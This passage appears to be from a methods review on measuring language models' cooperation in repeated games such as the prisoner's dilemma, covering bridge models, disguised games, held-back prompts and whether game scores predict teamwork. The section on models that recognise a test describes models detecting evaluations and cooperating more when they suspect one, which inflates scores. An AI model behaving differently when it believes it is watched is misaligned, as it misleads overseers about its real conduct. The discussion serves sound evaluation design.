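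Comparing A and C through a bridge model adds noise. If each score is based on 315 games, and under the same assumptions as before, a direct comparison has a standard error of 3.6 points. With one bridge model, B, the standard error rises to 5.1 points because B's score enters the calculation twice. With four bridge models, it is 4.0 points.

A bigger problem is that a change of harness may not affect every model equally. If its effect varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 points, again an assumed value, estimating the missing model's score from four bridge models leaves an error of about 11 points, and playing more games does not reduce it. The spread among the bridge models can help reveal this problem. If one gains 2 points between editions and another gains 25, their results do not show how much the missing model would have gained.

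Models with public weights make the best bridges because no company can withdraw them. Many of the suspected changes involved hosted copies of such models, so the organizers should save the weights and run the models on their own machines.

Using the same opponents can also help make results from different model versions comparable. *MINDGAMES* (2026), which grew out of a competition at NeurIPS 2025, keeps a reference set of the top entries and a fixed procedure for playing against them offline. A new model can play the same opponents years later, provided everything those entries run on is still available.

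### Games that models already know

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) proposes six requirements for social simulations with language models, one of which is that the models should not recognize the experiment. For a September 2026 version, the researchers gave six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the instructions from 576 published studies and asked them to infer what each study was about. The models were right 65 percent of the time overall, 84 percent for strategic games and social dilemmas, and 91 percent for public goods and shared-resource games.

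An earlier pilot with models such as GPT-4o found a recognition rate of 51 percent, and the researchers took the later rise as a sign that recognition grows with capability. That is plausible, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so part of the rise may come from the choice of studies. Testing old and new models on the same prompts would show whether it does.

A model can recognize a game without playing it from memory. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, criticized an experiment in which groups of models had developed shared naming conventions. They showed 14 models the rules and asked whether the rules resembled any known theory. Most models identified a coordination game and gave the best move after a success. Barrie and Törnberg argue that the models in the experiment may therefore have been reproducing published results.

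*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends the original experiment, in which a determined minority could overturn a convention that everyone already shared. A player recalling the best strategy from a textbook would have kept to the convention, so such recall cannot explain the reversal. Payne and Alloui-Cros make a related argument about the prisoner's dilemma, where models faced unfamiliar opponents and developed distinct styles. These styles are weaker evidence because two models could have learned different habits from their training data.

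A tester can try to separate recall from reasoning by disguising the game. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) gives an example in which players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is tic-tac-toe on a magic square, with the same possible games, but it looks nothing like the original. A model that has memorized tic-tac-toe positions should play the number version noticeably worse.

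The mildest way to disguise the prisoner's dilemma is to multiply the payoffs by 7 and add 12, which turns the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0 into 47, 33, 19 and 12. The threshold for cooperation is still (47 − 33)/(47 − 19) = 0.5, and subtracting 12 and dividing by 7 converts the scores back to the original units. The change barely affects comparability, though models may still react to the larger numbers.

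Changing the ratios between the payoffs is a stronger test. With payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0, the threshold drops to 0.25, so a model that reasons about incentives has more reason to cooperate, while one that repeats textbook answers may not change its play. However, this is a different game, so its scores can't be compared with those of earlier versions unless those versions play it too.

Barrie and Törnberg doubt that superficial disguises prevent recognition and suggest inventing entirely new games. But a new game has no human data and no established solution. A disguised game may also be harder to read, so a lower score on it is evidence that the model recalled the original only if the model can answer basic questions about the rules in both versions.

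### Models that recognize a test

A model may also notice that it is being tested, whichever game it is playing. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models 413 test transcripts mixed with 333 transcripts from real use and asked which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three closed families, the newest model scored highest. Scores rose from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI's models and from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google's.

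Anthropic's models rose from 0.76 to 0.89, but that series starts with a small Haiku model and ends with a large Opus, so size may explain part of the increase. All these figures also come from asking the models directly, so they measure what a model can detect when prompted, and it may never consider the question while playing.

Whether a model recognizes a test and whether that recognition changes its behavior are separate questions, as *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) stresses after experiments with 37 open models. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), at least one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

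A new version can score higher on the benchmark without cooperating more in real use. Suppose two versions both cooperate 60 percent of the time in real use. The old one never treats a game as a likely test. The new one treats 90 percent of benchmark games as likely tests and cooperates 80 percent of the time in those. Its measured rate is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 78 percent, 18 points above the old version's, though users would see no improvement.

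A two-letter choice with a payoff table is very easy to recognize as a test. Evaluators could disguise it by embedding the same payoffs in an ordinary-looking task, such as two purchasing agents dividing a delivery slot, and compare results from the two formats. After each game, they can ask the model in a separate call whether the transcript looks like a test, so that the question doesn't influence play. If recognition differs sharply between model versions, evaluators should report the difference next to the cooperation rates.

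### Training to the score

Companies have an incentive to do well on any test whose results customers read. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites evidence that selective reporting of commercial results distorted comparisons on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. None of the studies of repeated games shows a company doing anything similar, and companies have had little to gain from it because popular leaderboards include almost no such games.

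Training a model to score well on this benchmark would not be difficult. Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning, for example, made Mistral contribute almost every time in a public goods game. A plain cooperation rate is especially easy to inflate, since a model that always cooperates gets a perfect score. Publishing the points earned against several fixed opponents, including a constant defector, would expose a model that does this.

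Held-back items offer some protection against models learning the test. A benchmark could have a public core that never changes, so that results stay comparable across editions, plus fresh prompts for each edition and a private reserve. If a new model version improves on the core but not on the fresh prompts, it has probably learned the core.

That check compares two differences (new minus old on the core, and new minus old on the fresh prompts), so it needs more games because four scores contribute error instead of two. Under the earlier assumptions, detecting a 10-point gap between the differences takes about 640 games for each score, before counting variation between wordings.

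Keeping prompts private has drawbacks. Outsiders cannot check them for mistakes, and several errors in the earlier studies were found only because their material was public. Running private prompts on a hosted model also discloses them to the company that hosts it. A reasonable compromise is to use each private set for one edition of the benchmark, then publish it and rerun it on whichever older models still exist.

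### Do game scores predict anything else?

Kumar and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. After the six games, the same 41 models worked in teams that analyzed data and wrote scientific reports while sharing a budget. Other language models graded each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness. The table shows, in hundredths of a point, how much each grade changed when a model's behavior in one game was one standard deviation higher, with the other measured factors held constant.

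| Behavior in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort when the weakest member sets the result | +1.9 | −3.9 | −9.6 |
| Contributions to prevent a disaster | +0.2 | +1.3 | −2.3 |
| Withdrawals from a pool needed for joint production | −2.3 | −16.2 | −23.2 |
| Taking from a shared resource | −6.5 | +65.1 | +4.3 |
| The same, when players can punish each other | +2.0 | −52.0 | +31.1 |
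| Contributions to the group's public good | −5.2 | +15.1 | −26.8 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative profiles robustly predict how well the teams do. The third row supports this best, since models that drained the common pool wrote worse reports by every measure. In the other rows, the direction of the relationship varies. Models that contributed more in the public goods game, which is the closest to a standard social dilemma, wrote less accurate and much less complete reports.

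The two rows on shared resources look unreliable. A 65-point effect on a 100-point scale is hard to believe, and the effect in the row below nearly cancels it. Regressions often produce large, opposite effects when two predictors measure almost the same thing.

The confidence intervals are probably too narrow as well, because the regression treats 3,473 combinations of model and task conditions as separate evidence and doesn't account for other lasting differences between models. Like ten moves in a game, these combinations are not independent observations. Each model has one score per game, so the evidence about those scores comes from 41 models, however many reports each team writes. The regression also uses eleven characteristics to explain differences among those 41 models. Kumar and colleagues describe the results only as associations.

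The games would make a quick screening test if the associations held up. One run of all six takes about 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for a single science task. None of the six is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, though, so the study does not show whether cooperation in that game predicts anything.

Scores respond sensibly to some basic changes in the game. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated about 91 percent of the time with generous partners and 18 percent with extortionate ones. They also cooperated more with partners who had a good reputation. Other changes affect models and people differently. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, people cooperated more when they kept the same partner than when partners changed, while the five open models,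 taken together, cooperated somewhat less when they kept the same partner.

The reputation study appeared in October 2026, but its models were already several months old. The newest models in any of these game studies are GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which played Huynh and colleagues' disaster game. Published results for the repeated prisoner's dilemma cover only earlier generations.

### From one score to a prediction

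Ye and colleagues argue that an exploratory result needs only modest evidence, a causal claim needs more, and policy advice needs the most. Claims based on a benchmark of successive models can likewise be ordered from the easiest to support to the hardest.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| This snapshot cooperates at a certain rate under this prompt | Valid answers, a full log and about 315 games for a margin of 5 points |
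| This snapshot cooperates more than that one | Both run together in one harness, with dozens of wordings unless the claim names a single prompt |
| Cooperation is rising within a model family | Four or more releases of matched size and reasoning, with fresh prompts as well as old ones |
| Cooperation is rising across the field | Several families, chosen by a rule set in advance, with size and opponents held constant |
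| Deployed agents will cooperate more | Evidence from the deployed task itself, with the same snapshot and instructions |

The numbers of games and wordings assume the correlation of 0.8 and the 20-point variation used earlier. For the second claim, Ye and colleagues suggest four useful verdicts. A difference is robust if it persists across the changes of wording, limited in scope if it holds only in some situations, sensitive to the implementation if it depends on irrelevant formatting, and inconclusive otherwise.

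Showing a trend across a model family takes more releases than most series have. If versions differ but follow no trend, every order is equally likely, so three versions will rise or fall steadily one time in three. With four versions the chance is 1 in 12, and with five it is 1 in 60. Affonso has three series of three releases each, and two of them move steadily in one direction. At least two would do so by chance about a quarter of the time. The versions in those two series clearly differ under his prompt, but the next release could move in either direction.

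Adding more models from the same few companies provides less evidence of a trend across the field than their number suggests, because they share training methods and data. A cooperation index averaged over many benchmarks could also mostly measure model size. Kearns found that when researchers extract a general ability from a large collection of scores, the result often mostly reflects the number of parameters.

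A prediction about deployed agents has to hold for models that were not used to build it. The researcher would publish the forecasts first, then record how those models behave in real negotiations or shared projects, and check whether the game scores predict that behavior better than a simple guess based on model size. With ten models, a correlation has to exceed 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the test could detect only a very strong relationship. With 41 independent models the threshold falls to 0.31, but models from the same family are not independent, so the actual threshold is higher.
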